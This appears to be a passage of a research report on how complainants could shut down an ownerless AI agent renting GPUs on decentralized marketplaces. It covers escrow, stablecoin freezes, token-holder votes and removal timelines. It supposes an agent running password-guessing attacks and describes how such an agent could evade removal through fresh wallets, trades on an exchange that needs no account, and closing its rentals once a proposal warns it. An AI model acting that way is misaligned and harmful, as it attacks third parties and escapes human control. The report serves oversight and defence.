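Approving wallets is a stronger control because it makes a new wallet useless until someone vouches for it. The same commenter suggested that hosts could trust an organization's list of people who had passed an identity check, or serve only students. The Provider Audit Working Group had a similar idea. One member, a team called Pi3 that won community funding for an open-source tool to audit hosts, wanted to offer identity-based audits of both hosts and tenants through specialist companies, but left the details for later. The group's last listed meeting was in July 2024, and there is no sign that Akash hosts can use such a service today.

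An identity check for tenants would come closest to addressing the problem of ownerless agents. But a verified name wouldn't prove that the person was still in charge of the agent, which is also a limit of the checks a marketplace company can make. Approval should therefore expire, as host certificates would under AEP-86, and the person should have to confirm at each renewal that they are still responsible for whatever the wallet rents.

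The cost falls on the host, which would have to turn away ordinary customers who hadn't gone through the check. An H100 rented for a whole month brings in about $1,993 at the price used earlier. Suppose a host could keep it rented 90% of the time by accepting anyone, but only 70% of the time with an allowlist. The allowlist would cost:

0.20 × $1,993 ≈ $399 a month

An eviction that leaves the same GPU empty for a day costs about $66. On rent alone, the allowlist would have to prevent about six evictions per GPU every month to pay for itself, and few hosts can have that many. A host that serves a university or handles sensitive work may have enough approved customers to lose very little by using an allowlist, and a host that has already had a warning from its internet provider could lose more than rent. Most others will probably accept anyone not on a blocklist.

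A host could also let unknown wallets rent one GPU but require approval for a whole machine. The order states how many GPUs the tenant wants, so the host's software could apply this rule before bidding. The host would keep most small customers and lose relatively little by evicting an unknown tenant. The rule would limit each wallet separately, so the host would still need to watch for several new wallets behaving like one tenant.

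## Cutting off payment: escrow and stablecoin freezes

A tenant that no host has blocked still has to pay rent, and a new wallet can't rent anything until somebody funds it. A complainant can therefore try to cut off the tenant's money instead of getting its container shut down. This is rarely fast enough to end an attack, because marketplaces take payment in advance and the tenant can keep using what it has paid for. But a tenant with no money left can't move to another host, whereas a single host can only block the tenant from its own machines.

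### How long an Akash deposit lasts

An Akash escrow account pays the host at every block, about 600 times an hour. The time left is simple to work out:

hours left = money in escrow ÷ hourly price

A deposit of $500 on a machine that costs $2 an hour lasts 250 hours, or about ten and a half days. The ledger lists prices per block in millionths of an ACT, so a complainant has to convert them to hourly prices first. A price of 3,333 millionths per block is about 2 ACT, or $2, an hour.

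Each deployment has one escrow account, even if it rents from several hosts. If a second lease at $3 an hour draws on the same $500, the money lasts only 100 hours and both leases end together. The ledger balance may also be slightly too high. According to an older Akash Network page, various actions trigger a settlement, which deducts the rent owed so far, so a complainant should subtract any rent accrued since the last settlement.

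When the money runs out, the lease changes to a state called "insufficient funds" and the containers stop, even if the lease has a reclamation window. The tenant must create a new deployment to restart them. The blockchain doesn't send low-balance warnings, so an ownerless agent with its own wallet could lose its machine through a bookkeeping error.

That could take months to happen. Akash Network recommends that tenants with long-running services deposit 30 to 90 days' rent. At $2 an hour, 90 days costs $4,320, and the tenant can add more at any time.

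### What Akash accepts, and whether anyone can freeze it

Akash now takes deposits in ACT, its dollar-pegged credit. Until March 2026 tenants could also pay in USDC, the stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. USDC payments made prices predictable but reduced demand for AKT, so Akash replaced them with the system described in Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*.

A tenant gets ACT by "burning" AKT, which means giving it up to an account that the blockchain's software controls. The software then creates ACT worth the same number of dollars. Daodu gave the price of AKT as $0.61 in early November. At that price, a $500 deposit would require:

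500 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 820 AKT

A small charge also applies, initially 0.25%. The conversion took about a minute on the test network, according to Akash Network's *BME Testnet Overview*. A tenant who pays by card through Console gets the same result, because Console buys the AKT and burns it. ACT doesn't expire, and a tenant can convert unspent ACT back into AKT.

Akash accepts AKT directly only when the creation of ACT is halted. The burned AKT backs the ACT in circulation, and the software stops creating ACT if the backing falls below 90% of what tenants hold. *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash* (Javed, 2026) gives the example of $10 million in ACT backed by 8.77 million AKT, where the halt would begin if AKT fell below about $1.03. Tenants can top up running deployments with AKT during a halt, so the halt wouldn't cut off a tenant that had some AKT.

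The specification includes no way to freeze one account's ACT. The halt applies to everybody, and Circle can't freeze a token it didn't issue. ACT isn't transferable, so a tenant can't send it to another wallet. But the instruction that creates ACT lets one wallet supply the AKT and another receive the ACT, so somebody with AKT can still fund another person's wallet.

Akash's move to Solana hasn't changed these rules. The November vote covered only the AKT token, and moving the marketplace needs a separate proposal, for which Daodu found no timeline. The new token could matter sooner, because Solana's standard lets whoever creates a token appoint a "freeze authority" that can block individual accounts. A complainant should check whether the Solana version of AKT has one.

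### Finding out which wallet pays

Before asking anyone to freeze funds, an investigator has to know which wallet pays for the deployment, and it may not be the tenant's. Akash Network's *Multi-depositor escrow account* describes a change that lets other accounts put money into a deployment's escrow without gaining control of its containers. Akash Network suggests this for grants, company purchasing departments and the automated funding of agents.

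Suppose a tenant's wallet holds $20, while a sponsor deposits $336 every week to cover a machine at $2 an hour. Freezing the tenant's wallet would achieve almost nothing. Finding the sponsor would be much more useful, since the sponsor may be a person who can be persuaded to stop paying. The sponsor may also be the agent's owner.

The investigator can trace the payer in three steps:

1. Look up the deposits into the deployment's escrow account, and note which wallet each came from.
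2. Find the transactions that created those wallets' ACT. Under the specification, each leaves a record of who supplied the AKT, who received the ACT, the amounts and the price.
3. Trace the AKT back to where somebody bought it. This may lead to Console, to an exchange, or to a wallet that holds stablecoins on another blockchain.

Tracing often fails at the third step because a wallet on Akash has a different address from one on Ethereum, and an exchange pools its customers' money. An outsider can see AKT leaving the exchange but can't tell which customer bought it. The exchange can link the two wallets, but it will usually need a legal request before it tells anyone.

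### How Tether and Circle freeze an address

Stablecoins are easier to freeze because a company controls the program that records who owns them. Tether, which issues USDT, the most widely held stablecoin, can use its program to stop an address from sending USDT, starting with the next block. It can also delete the balance of an address it has already frozen.

Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), an analysis of blockchain data, describes a single key that controls both instructions, while BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, describes a wallet that needs more than one signature. Both can be right, since the program may recognize a single address whose actions several people have to approve.

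Only Tether can freeze USDT, though a court or the police can ask it to. According to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a freeze may begin with Tether's own decision, a request from law enforcement or a sanctions listing. In 2026, Tether cooperated with US authorities to freeze $344 million, according to Akin Gump's *Cryptolink newsletter April 2026 updates*. A private complainant can write to Tether, but a police request is probably much more likely to succeed.

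Circle can block an address in much the same way, except that a blocked address can't receive USDC either. Its policy has generally been to wait for a legal order unless the network itself is at risk. It has also frozen far fewer addresses than Tether. On Ethereum, Bitquery counted 808 addresses frozen by Circle and more than 3,000 by Tether.

Bitquery's totals for Tether run from November 2017 to 12 August 2026:

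| | Ethereum | Tron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes | 3,068 | 8,017 | 11,085 |
| Held when frozen | $2.01 billion | $3.83 billion | $5.85 billion |
| Later destroyed | $0.85 billion | $0.58 billion | $1.43 billion |
| Addresses later released | 345 | 958 | 1,303 |

The counts seem reliable. Bitquery found 4,166 freezes in 2025, while BlockSec counted 4,163 addresses that year.

Most of these addresses held far more than a GPU tenant needs. The median balance on Ethereum was $53,300, enough to rent an H100 for more than two years at the Akash price used earlier. But about one in six of the addresses with any money held less than $1,000, so a small balance doesn't rule out a freeze, though some of these smaller addresses were probably part of larger cases.

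An official sanctions listing is the most reliable way to get a wallet frozen. The US Treasury had listed 180 of the addresses Bitquery examined, and Tether had frozen all 180. But a complainant is unlikely to get the Treasury to sanction a wallet over one container.

### How long a freeze takes

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how long a freeze takes after a request. The blockchain records when a freeze took effect but not when someone requested it, and neither company promises a response time in any of these sources.

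On Tron, the last step alone can take up to 44 minutes, BlockSec found. One person submits the freeze and another has to confirm it. The submission is public, so people can move their money before the freeze takes effect. BlockSec cites a Cointelegraph report that people moved more than $78 million during such gaps.

Bitquery measured a much longer period, from the day an address first received USDT to the day Tether froze it. It then calculated how much of the money had left by that time:

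| Time from first payment to freeze | Money gone, Ethereum | Money gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

Bitquery's figures are good evidence that a late freeze catches little money. In 2026 only about one freeze in five came within a week of the first payment. But the figures don't fully support Bitquery's conclusion that Tether's success depends almost entirely on its speed, because they count ordinary spending as money gone, and an address in use for a year has had longer to spend.

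A week's rent on one H100 is about $459. An agent that received money weekly and promptly moved it into escrow would often have little left in its stablecoin wallet by the time the issuer froze it.

A mistaken freeze can lock up the owner's money for more than a year. Among addresses that Tether eventually released, the median wait was 386 days on Ethereum and 49 on Tron. BlockSec gives a median of 18.2 days, but it counted only addresses that Tether both froze and released in 2025, which excludes anyone who waited more than a year. Tether may also destroy the money before the owner can challenge the freeze. According to EMM Legal, it destroyed more than half of the USDT frozen in 2025.

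It is less clear how many freezes are mistakes. Bitquery treats the 1,303 released addresses as frozen by mistake because only four had ever carried a label linking them to crime. But about 95% of the addresses still frozen have no such label either, so lacking one is weak evidence of innocence. A complainant should still be sure they have the right wallet before naming it to Tether or the police.

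### What a freeze leaves running

A freeze on a stablecoin wallet usually stops future top-ups without affecting the money already in escrow. Suppose an agent rents a GPU on Akash for a hypothetical $2 an hour and has $1,800 in four places.

| Where the money is | Amount | Does freezing the USDT wallet block it? |
|---|---|---|
| USDT in the agent's wallet | $1,000 | Yes |
| AKT it has already bought | $200 | No |
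| ACT it hasn't deposited | $100 | No |
| The deployment's escrow | $500 | No |

Before the freeze, the agent could pay for 900 hours. The freeze removes more than half of its money, but the remaining $800 can keep the container running for another 400 hours, or almost 17 days, if the price of AKT doesn't change. If the agent can't convert its AKT and ACT, the escrow alone still lasts 250 hours.

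The freeze may also trap some of the agent's later income, because a frozen USDT address can still receive payments but can't send them out. People have sent $918 million to addresses after Tether froze them. But the freeze covers only USDT at one address on one blockchain. It doesn't affect USDC in the same wallet or stop a sponsor from depositing ACT from somewhere else.

A freeze is therefore more useful for preventing the next rental than for ending the current one, so the complainant still has to ask the host to close the lease. But if the host acts alone, the agent may get back some of the money the freeze did not reach.

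### Could an issuer freeze the escrow itself?

When Akash accepted USDC, freezing one tenant's escrow would have harmed the others. According to the older Akash Network page, escrow balances are held in a module account, which the blockchain's software controls instead of a person. The software tracks how much belongs to each deployment, but the money is pooled.

A stablecoin issuer can freeze a whole address but not one tenant's share of it. If the account held USDC for 1,000 tenants, freezing it to stop one tenant would also have blocked the other 999 tenants' money. Hosts could have lost access to rent they had already earned, so Circle would have needed an extraordinary reason to freeze the account.

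Stablecoin freezes are no longer a concern for deposits made in ACT, because the escrow holds no tokens issued by Circle or Tether. They could become a concern again if Akash moves its marketplace to Solana and accepts stablecoins again. If each deployment then had its own escrow address, the issuer could freeze that address without affecting other tenants.

Vast.ai, io.net and Clore.ai keep a tenant's balance in their own records. Once a tenant has bought credit with a stablecoin, freezing the sending wallet doesn't cancel the credit. Freezing the receiving wallet would hurt the company or its payment firm, and possibly many other customers. The simplest way to block the tenant's credit is for the marketplace to suspend the account.

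### When a prepaid balance runs out elsewhere

The formula for time left works on any marketplace that charges by the hour, provided the complainant includes storage and data charges. Marketplaces differ widely in what they do when that time runs out.

| | How the tenant pays | What happens without enough money |
|---|---|---|
| Akash | ACT in the deployment's escrow | Containers stop, and the tenant needs a new deployment |
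| Vast.ai | Credit bought by card or cryptocurrency | Instances stop, but their data stays on the machine |
| io.net | Payment before the rental begins | The deployment pauses and may fail |
| Clore.ai | A prepaid balance, charged by the minute | A warning, a short grace period, then termination and loss of data |

On Vast.ai, running out of money is more like a pause than an eviction. According to its *Billing* guide, the company keeps the data so that the tenant can retrieve it, and continues to charge for storage. The tenant may be able to restart the instance after adding credit. This is a drawback for a complainant who wants the program removed permanently, but it gives the police more time to obtain evidence.

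Clore.ai allows a much shorter grace period, about five to ten minutes according to its *FAQ*, after which the order ends and the data is lost. The marketplace accepts bitcoin, USDT, USDC and its own token. A bitcoin deposit typically takes about 20 minutes to arrive, so a tenant who waits for the warning before paying in bitcoin will probably be too late. A complainant who wants the files preserved must ask before the balance reaches zero.

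An io.net tenant pays at checkout, before the machine starts. According to the company's guide *Deploy cluster and pay*, io.net destroys a new cluster if the tenant doesn't complete payment within 20 minutes. Stopping the payment during that time can prevent the rental, but stopping a later payment doesn't cancel hours the tenant has already bought. According to *IO Credits*, if a rental ends early, io.net returns the unused money as credits worth $1 each. Unless io.net also blocks those credits, the tenant could spend them on another machine.

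Automatic top-ups can let a customer spend more than these balances show. Vast.ai can charge a saved card when credit runs low, and io.net offers a similar reload when a balance falls below $50, according to *What payment methods does io.net accept*. A customer with $10 left may therefore be able to keep spending up to their card's credit limit.

### Cards and exchanges

Several firms can block a card payment. The issuing bank can cancel the card. Stripe, which processes cards for Vast.ai and io.net, can decline a charge, and the marketplace can remove the card from the account. If an agent is using a stolen card, the cardholder can report it to the bank, which has a strong reason to act because it may have to refund the money.

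A rental can keep running after the bank cancels the tenant's card. Murty writes in *Automatic Escrow Top-Up* that in Akash's early days, tenants who forgot to add money could find their program offline without warning. Console's automatic top-ups have made that less likely, and Akash Network describes a card setting that buys enough credit each day to cover the coming week. If the bank cancels the card just after such a charge, an H100 could keep running for about seven days on roughly $459 of credit, unless Console's operator closed the deployment.

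If Stripe dropped a whole marketplace because of one tenant, every customer who pays by card would have to find another way to pay. Stripe might threaten this if a marketplace ignored fraud, but a complaint about a single container is unlikely to persuade it.

Cryptocurrency payments can pass through companies as well. Vast.ai accepts them through Coinbase and Crypto.com, and io.net uses a firm called Spherepay for USDC, according to *What are IO Credits?*. These firms can refuse a payment from a wallet they consider suspicious. An exchange where the payer has an account can also freeze the customer's balance, refuse a withdrawal and, after a legal request, name the customer. Most large exchanges check identities, but the verified account holder may be a sponsor or a victim of theft rather than the agent's owner.

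Much of the money in frozen wallets also came from exchanges. Bitquery found that six Binance wallets had each paid about 1,400 addresses that Tether later froze. This suggests that an investigator who traces a wallet's money back has a good chance of reaching a company that has a customer's name. The payments aren't evidence that Binance did anything wrong, since it couldn't have known which addresses Tether would freeze years later.

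An agent that earns its own cryptocurrency may never use such a company. Console buys AKT on Osmosis, an exchange that runs on a blockchain and doesn't require customers to open accounts. An agent could trade there too, and then burn the AKT for ACT. A stablecoin issuer could still freeze any USDT or USDC the agent held before the trade. If the agent's customers paid it in AKT, there would be no card, exchange account or stablecoin to block, and the complainant would have to go back to the host.

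## Removal by a vote of token holders

If a host refuses to act and no company controls the tenant's account or money, a complainant on Akash can still appeal to the holders of AKT, who vote on the blockchain's rules and software. But the holders cannot close one tenant's lease by a vote alone. They would have to approve new software, which takes more than a week under the ordinary procedure.

### How a proposal passes

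Akash uses the standard voting procedure of the Cosmos toolkit. According to Cosmos SDK's *x/gov*, anyone can file a proposal with a deposit, and voting opens once the deposit reaches a minimum. Holders get one vote for each token they have staked, meaning pledged to one of Akash's roughly 100 validators.

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Deposit | 1,000 AKT, or about $610 at the early November price |
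| Voting period | 7 days |
| Quorum | 33.4% of staked tokens must vote |
| Threshold | More than half of the votes, leaving out abstentions |
| Veto | The proposal fails if at least a third of all votes are "no with veto" |

The deposit and quorum come from Akash Network's *v1.0.0* (2025), the proposal for the October 2025 upgrade. The voting period was two weeks until holders approved Akash Network's *Voting Period Change* (2022). The threshold and veto are the toolkit's defaults, according to Cosmos SDK's *Concepts*, and a chain can change them by vote.

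Daodu reports that about 60 million AKT, or 97.3% of the votes, backed moving AKT to Solana in the November 2026 vote, with a turnout of 69.4%. Those figures imply about 89 million staked AKT and a quorum of just under 30 million. If only the quorum voted, about 15 million AKT, worth roughly $9 million, could pass a proposal.

Turnout has usually been well above the quorum. It was 91.09% in the 2022 vote on the voting period and 49.76% for a spending request in October 2025 (Akash Network, *Decentralized Cloud Foundation Operational Expenses*, 2025). These figures overstate how many people take part, because a holder who doesn't vote inherits their validator's vote. A complainant therefore has reason to start with the largest validators.

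### The shortest time from filing to effect

Voting can open immediately if the proposer pays the whole deposit when filing the proposal, but it runs for the full period even when the result is obvious. A change to a setting can take effect as soon as the vote passes, but new software takes longer because the proposal names a later block at which validators switch to it.

In October 2025 that block came 13 or 14 hours after voting closed, and the whole process took a little under eight days from filing. For the June 2024 upgrade in Akash Network's *v0.36.0* (2024), the block came about a day after voting closed.

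The 2025 upgrade also introduced expedited votes. Murty's *Akash Mainnet 14* says urgent changes can pass in "a fraction of the time" but gives no number of hours. The toolkit's default is 24 hours, with a larger deposit and a threshold of about two-thirds. Among other chains, Lava Network's *Governance Parameters* lists three hours, while a Cosmos Hub proposal suggested a week. Anyone planning an urgent proposal should therefore query Akash's current setting.

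| Change | Ordinary vote | Expedited vote, if Akash uses the 24-hour default |
|---|---|---|
| A setting | 7 days | 1 day |
| New software | About 7½ days | About 1½ days |

An expedited proposal that misses the higher threshold continues as an ordinary one, so trying the faster route costs little time.

These minimum times assume that the software is ready. Developers can finish it while people vote. Akash planned to publish the October 2025 release only about 48 hours before the upgrade, when most of the voting period had passed. In an expedited vote, developers would have to write nearly all of the software before filing the proposal. Akash Network's *Q4 2025 Report* describes full upgrades as requiring "weeks of coordination", which is probably a better guide to an ordinary case than the minimum.

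### What holders can change today

The simplest proposals change a setting for everyone. For example, Akash Network's *Decrease the minimum deposit amount for deployment and bid transactions* proposed cutting both deposits from 5 AKT to 0.5 AKT. Raising the minimum to $500 to keep out an agent with $300 would also keep out a student with $300.

Holders could also shorten the longest permitted reclamation window from 30 days to, say, 24 hours. This wouldn't speed up the eviction of a tenant who already had a 30-day window, because the blockchain stores the agreed length in the lease.

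If Akash implements AEP-86, holders will also be able to act against hosts and auditors. They could revoke one or all of a host's certificates, cancel every certificate an auditor issued, or take some or all of a host's deposit. Akash Network intends the last measure mainly for hosts that misrepresent their hardware. But the instruction to take a deposit includes only a written reason, so holders could presumably also use it against a host that kept running an attacker's workload.

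That threat would be weak against a small host. At Level 2, a host with eight GPUs would put up 400 AKT for them, about $244, plus smaller sums for its other hardware. A complainant would have to tie up more than twice as much to file the proposal, and anything the host lost would go to the community fund. Revoking the host's certificates wouldn't end its current leases either.

Token holders on Akash Network can't order a lease closed, even unanimously. A proposal can carry only instructions that the governance system has the authority to sign, and closing a lease needs the tenant's or the host's signature. None of the nine kinds of proposal in AEP-86 names a tenant or a lease, and Akash's specification for reclamation doesn't include a vote among the ways to end a lease.

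### The software an eviction would need

Developers could write a version of Akash's software that closed the tenant's deployments once, at the upgrade block. It could reuse the steps the blockchain follows when a tenant closes a deployment, ending each lease and paying the hosts what they have earned, and it could ignore any reclamation window. The hosts' software would then detect the closed leases and remove the containers.

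Holders would have to decide what to do with the unspent deposit, because returning it would help pay for the tenant's next rental. To keep the same wallet out afterwards, the software would also need to check each transaction against a list of refused addresses before accepting it. A more useful change would be to add a type of proposal that closes a named lease, so that later votes wouldn't need new software.

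Validators have to install the upgrade. The old version stops at the chosen block, and the chain continues only when validators with more than two-thirds of the stake are running the new one. According to Akash Network's *Akash v1.0.0 Node Upgrade Guide*, validators can switch by hand or use a program called Cosmovisor to do it automatically. Hosts that run their own blockchain node would have to update it too.

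Nobody can open or close a lease during the upgrade. Akash Network expected the October 2025 upgrade to take 60 to 90 minutes. A smaller change might take less time, and containers that are already running should be unaffected. But this is still a large interruption to remove one tenant, whom the host could remove with a single command.

Akash can now also change some of its rules through small programs on the blockchain that need special permission to install. Akash Network expects them to make updates faster. Such a program couldn't close somebody else's lease unless the core software gave it that power, so the first eviction would probably still need a full upgrade.

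### Juno took seven weeks to seize one holder's tokens

Juno, like Akash, is a blockchain built with the Cosmos toolkit, which makes it the closest precedent for an Akash vote. In 2021 it gave free tokens to people who had staked on the Cosmos Hub, capped at 50,000 JUNO each. One investor collected far more through about 50 wallets. He said he was managing other people's money and denied doing anything wrong.

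In March 2022 holders voted on whether to reduce his holding to 50,000 JUNO. About 41% of the votes were in favour, 34% were against, 22% were abstentions, and most of the rest were vetoes. Abstentions don't count towards the threshold, so the proposal passed with roughly 52%. But this vote was only a statement of intent, and the tokens stayed where they were until a second vote approved the software to move them. That vote passed on 29 April with about 72% in favour.

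The upgrade in early May took about 3 million JUNO, then worth around $36 million, and sent them to the wrong address. Somebody had pasted a transaction's identifier instead of the address, and none of the validators who installed the software had noticed. Nobody could use the tokens at that address, so the developers needed another software change to recover them.

The investor's tokens were still there after seven weeks, but an agent that can rent elsewhere within minutes has no reason to wait. A similar mistake in an Akash eviction proposal, such as one wrong deployment number in the software, could remove an innocent tenant.

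Akash holders don't appear to have voted on anything similar. The nearest case listed on Akash Network's old forum is a January 2023 post about a company that runs validators, titled "Censure Allnodes for insecure VaaS practices". The post drew no replies, and a censure would not have affected the company's machines.

### Sui's validators froze the money before anyone voted

On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on the Sui blockchain, and moved about $60 million of it to Ethereum. Within hours, and without a vote, Sui's validators added the thief's addresses to a list on their own machines and refused to process transactions from those addresses. That froze about $162 million, or 73% of the total.

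The vote came later and decided what to do with the frozen money. It opened on 27 May and passed two days later, with 90.9% of the network's stake in favour. An upgrade then let a designated address, without the thief's key, move the money into a wallet that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm controlled jointly.

| | Juno, 2022 | Sui, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 3 million JUNO, worth $36 million when moved | $162 million of the $223 million stolen |
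| What validators did at once | Nothing | Refused the thief's transactions within hours |
| What the votes decided | To take all but 50,000 JUNO | To return the frozen money |
| Time until the final vote passed | About six weeks after the first vote | One week after the theft |

The Sui case is good evidence that validators can act quickly when they agree. But few complaints about a container will be as clear as that case, which was an obvious theft with many victims and most of the money still on the network.

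### Could Akash's validators do the same?

Akash's validators could stop a tenant's transactions, but that would take more coordination than just leaving them out of their own blocks. Validators take turns assembling blocks, and a transaction needs only one of them to include it. If validators with 90% of the turns left a transaction out, it would still be included after an average of ten blocks, or about a minute.

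A stronger method would be for validators to withhold approval from any block that contained the tenant's transactions. According to KYVE, another network, a third of its validators can always make a governance proposal fail by censoring transactions. A similar group on Akash could block a tenant. Whenever a validator outside the group included one of the tenant's transactions in a block, the network would have to try again, which would slow block production.

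Even a complete freeze wouldn't evict the tenant, because a running container needs no new transactions and the escrow would keep paying the host. The freeze would stop the tenant from adding money, accepting another host's bid, or closing the deployment to recover its deposit. It could keep the tenant's money in escrow during a vote, but someone could still add money from another wallet. The complainant would still need the host to stop the program.

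Akash's validators have installed urgent software before a vote. According to Akash Network's *v1.2.0*, the March 2026 upgrade publicly released a security fix that validators had already received privately. Akash Network's *Akash Mainnet 18 Upgrade* also describes a Discord channel where validators coordinate if an upgrade goes wrong. Validators can therefore cooperate quickly, but this is weak evidence that they would do so against a tenant, because a flaw in the blockchain's software threatens all of them, while an attack from one container may not affect any.

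Stellar, a payments blockchain, has an official procedure for freezing individual ledger entries by changing the network's configuration. The upgrade that added it went live on 6 May 2026, after validators voted. Akash could adopt a similar procedure, but it would also need a way to close leases.

Akash's planned move to Solana could change who has these powers. Solana's validators serve thousands of unrelated projects and don't answer to AKT holders, so they would have much less reason to block one GPU tenant. But whoever held the key for updating Akash's marketplace program could change it without asking validators to install anything, so a vote might take effect faster if AKT holders controlled that key. The marketplace plan Daodu describes includes at least six weeks of testing with hosts and then a 14-day rehearsal, so the move can't help remove a current tenant.

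### io.net and Vast.ai don't need a vote

io.net has its own token, IO, but holders don't appear to vote on individual customers or rentals, so a complainant should write to the company instead. Vast.ai's rentals don't depend on a token vote either. Both companies can act much faster than Akash's holders, but a complainant who disagrees with their decision can't appeal to a wider group.

### Should token holders vote on tenants?

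A vote is most attractive when a tenant has leases with many hosts. If 40 hosts were each running part of an attack and half of them ignored complaints, voters could approve one software change that closed all 40 leases, including any with a 30-day reclamation window. Everyone could also read the accusation and the evidence, and the tenant or its owner could reply before any lease was closed, which a marketplace company doesn't have to allow.

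A proposal would also warn the tenant, because it would publicly name the tenant's wallet for a week. In that time the tenant could close its deployments, recover the deposits and rent again from a new wallet, without having to defeat the proposal. It could easily copy its program to the new deployment, unlike the thief on Sui, who couldn't move the frozen money to a new address.

Holders may also be poor judges of the evidence. Their voting power depends on how many tokens they have staked, and most cannot examine a container or a victim's server logs. They are used to approving technical proposals almost unanimously. Akash Network's *v0.26.0* (2023) passed with 97.14% in favour, and the October 2025 upgrade had no votes against it. If holders approved an eviction as readily as an upgrade, a false accusation could easily pass. Juno's first vote suggests they would be more divided over a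 named person, but that proposal still passed.

Token holders have a financial reason not to evict an ownerless agent that pays its rent. Every workload on Akash burns some AKT, which supports the token's price, and Akash Network expects autonomous agents to become the main buyers of computing power. One tenant's rent is too small to matter to most holders, but a rule against such agents could exclude the customers they hope to attract. An agent could also vote on its own eviction, since staking doesn't require a legal identity, though 820 AKT would give it only about 0.0009% of the votes.

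Removing one tenant would also show governments and companies that the network can remove tenants, and they might ask it to remove others, including some who had only offended someone powerful. Defenders of the Sui freeze can reply that its validators already had this power, and that refusing to use it would have left the victims without their money. That reply is weaker for a container on Akash, because its host can usually stop the container without changing the rules for anyone else.

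Holders could do more good by voting on general rules. For instance, they could exempt documented attacks from the reclamation window so that a host could close the lease at once. This would help every later complainant, whichever wallet the attacker used.

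## How long removal takes from start to finish

An Akash host's command to close a lease takes effect within seconds. Most of the time passes before that, while the victim notices the attack, works out whom to tell and waits for a person to act. Token-holder votes have a timetable, but few other steps in a removal do, so any estimate of the whole process has to combine a few documented figures with many assumptions.

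### One agent on three marketplaces

In this hypothetical case, an agent with no owner rents a container from an Akash host, another on a Vast.ai machine, and a cluster on io.net. It uses all three to guess passwords on a small company's server, and the company complains. Each cell gives the estimated removal time for a fast case, then for a slow one.

| Stage | Akash | Vast.ai | io.net | Basis |
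|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | 5 min / 16 days | 5 min / 16 days | 5 min / 16 days | Fast: assumed. Slow: measured for phishing |
| Trace it | 20 min / 1 day | 1 hour / 3 days | 1 hour / 3 days | Assumed |
| Persuade someone to act | 30 min / 7 days | 4 hours / 7 days | 4 hours / 7 days | Fast: assumed. Slow: based on scam websites |
| Stop the container | 1 min / 1 min | 5 min / 1 day | 5 min / 1 day | Akash: documented command. Others: assumed |
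| **Total until it stops** | **56 min / 24 days** | **5 hours 10 min / 27 days** | **5 hours 10 min / 27 days** | |
| End the contract | At once / 30 days later | At once / on its end date | At once / when the paid hours end | Akash and slow figures: documented. Other fast figures: assumed |

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), a study of phishing domains, provides the slow estimate for detection time. Domains that attackers registered themselves took a median of 16.3 days to detect, compared with 86 days for hijacked domains. A company under attack could easily detect the attack sooner, because the evidence is in its own logs.

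Tracing takes longer on Vast.ai and io.net because the victim may not learn which company to write to until the internet provider or the host replies.

The four-hour figure for persuading Vast.ai or io.net is a guess. The nearest published figure is from TensorDock, which has a 24-hour standard for answering messages and says it often replies faster. That standard is for customers, and a non-customer with a complaint may wait longer.

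No published figures show whether Vast.ai or io.net stops a container faster, so the table gives the same estimates for both. Customers of io.net can terminate a cluster from its web page, and the company's staff can presumably do the same. The slow estimate is a day because a machine may have lost contact with the company.

An Akash host that agreed to the longest notice period could still switch off the container on day 24, but the lease would stay open until day 54 unless the deposit ran out first.

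### How quickly hosting firms act on complaints

Researchers have timed removals at ordinary hosting firms for years. Most measure from the complaint or from when a site appears on a blocklist, so their figures leave out the time it takes to notice the abuse.

The newest measurement, from October 2026, is in *ReDence* (2026), which ran a scam-detecting program on newly certified web domains for four weeks and confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand. It reported each site to its provider as soon as the site was found, then checked for seven days whether it was still online. The share of sites that were unavailable rose from 17.7% to 41.3%, so about 29% of the sites that were up at the start went offline within the week, though some may have done so for reasons other than the report.

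The median time to go offline ranged from 40 hours for sites impersonating banks to 163 hours for fake debt collectors. These medians appear to cover only sites that went offline within the week. Fewer than half of all the sites did, so the median for the whole group must be longer than seven days. The table therefore uses seven days as its slow figure for persuasion, though this isn't a worst case. Of the 71 providers, 27 never replied, 18 acknowledged the report without explaining what they did next, and 26 confirmed that the reports had helped them take down 583 sites.

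Removal speed depended heavily on the kind of abuse. After a week, 80.5% of the fake bank sites were offline, compared with 36.8% of the fake debt collector sites. Banks probably look for their own impersonators, and abuse staff recognize a fake login page at once. Abuse staff are also familiar with password guessing, so they should act faster on a complaint about it than on one about an AI agent with no owner.

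Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) gives some idea of the long tail. It counts servers that control networks of hijacked machines. In the first half of 2026, the cloud company DigitalOcean had 1,017 newly observed control servers and 77 active ones. Spamhaus doesn't publish removal times, but if 77 is typical of any one day, a rough average follows:

1,017 ÷ 181 days ≈ 5.6 new servers a day

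77 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 14 days online

The same sum for Contabo, a German hosting firm with 374 new servers and 14 active ones, gives about a week.

Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, can be much faster. *INFERMAL* (2025) reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars. The domains lasted 70 minutes on average after they appeared on a blocklist, and 17 hours at most. Unreported domains lasted 61 minutes on average, so the reports did not visibly speed up removal. Registrars may already have been getting the same information from abuse feeds. Disabling a domain leaves the program on the server running, so these times are a poor guide to how long it takes to stop a container.

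Older figures vary just as widely. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) reports that phishing pages on one network, Netmihan Communication, lasted an average of 26 minutes in the second quarter of 2021. abuse.ch, a project that tracks malware, sent 38,924 reports to hosting firms, and the malware took an average of three days, two hours and 33 minutes to go offline (abuse.ch, 2018). By January 2019 the average had risen to more than a week (abuse.ch, 2019).

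### Would a GPU host be faster?

An attentive Akash host should be able to remove a workload days faster than most of these firms. Many of the malware sites that abuse.ch reported were hijacked websites, so the hosting firm had to get an innocent customer to clean up or risk taking a business offline. A GPU host more often deals with a tenant who rented the machine to misuse it, and can usually just close the lease.

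But somebody with a GPU at home may never see the complaint. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of shared hosting providers, found that even many professionals don't closely monitor abuse or make customers fix problems, partly because they believe nothing in a customer's environment can harm their own infrastructure. A GPU host could easily think the same about a customer's container.

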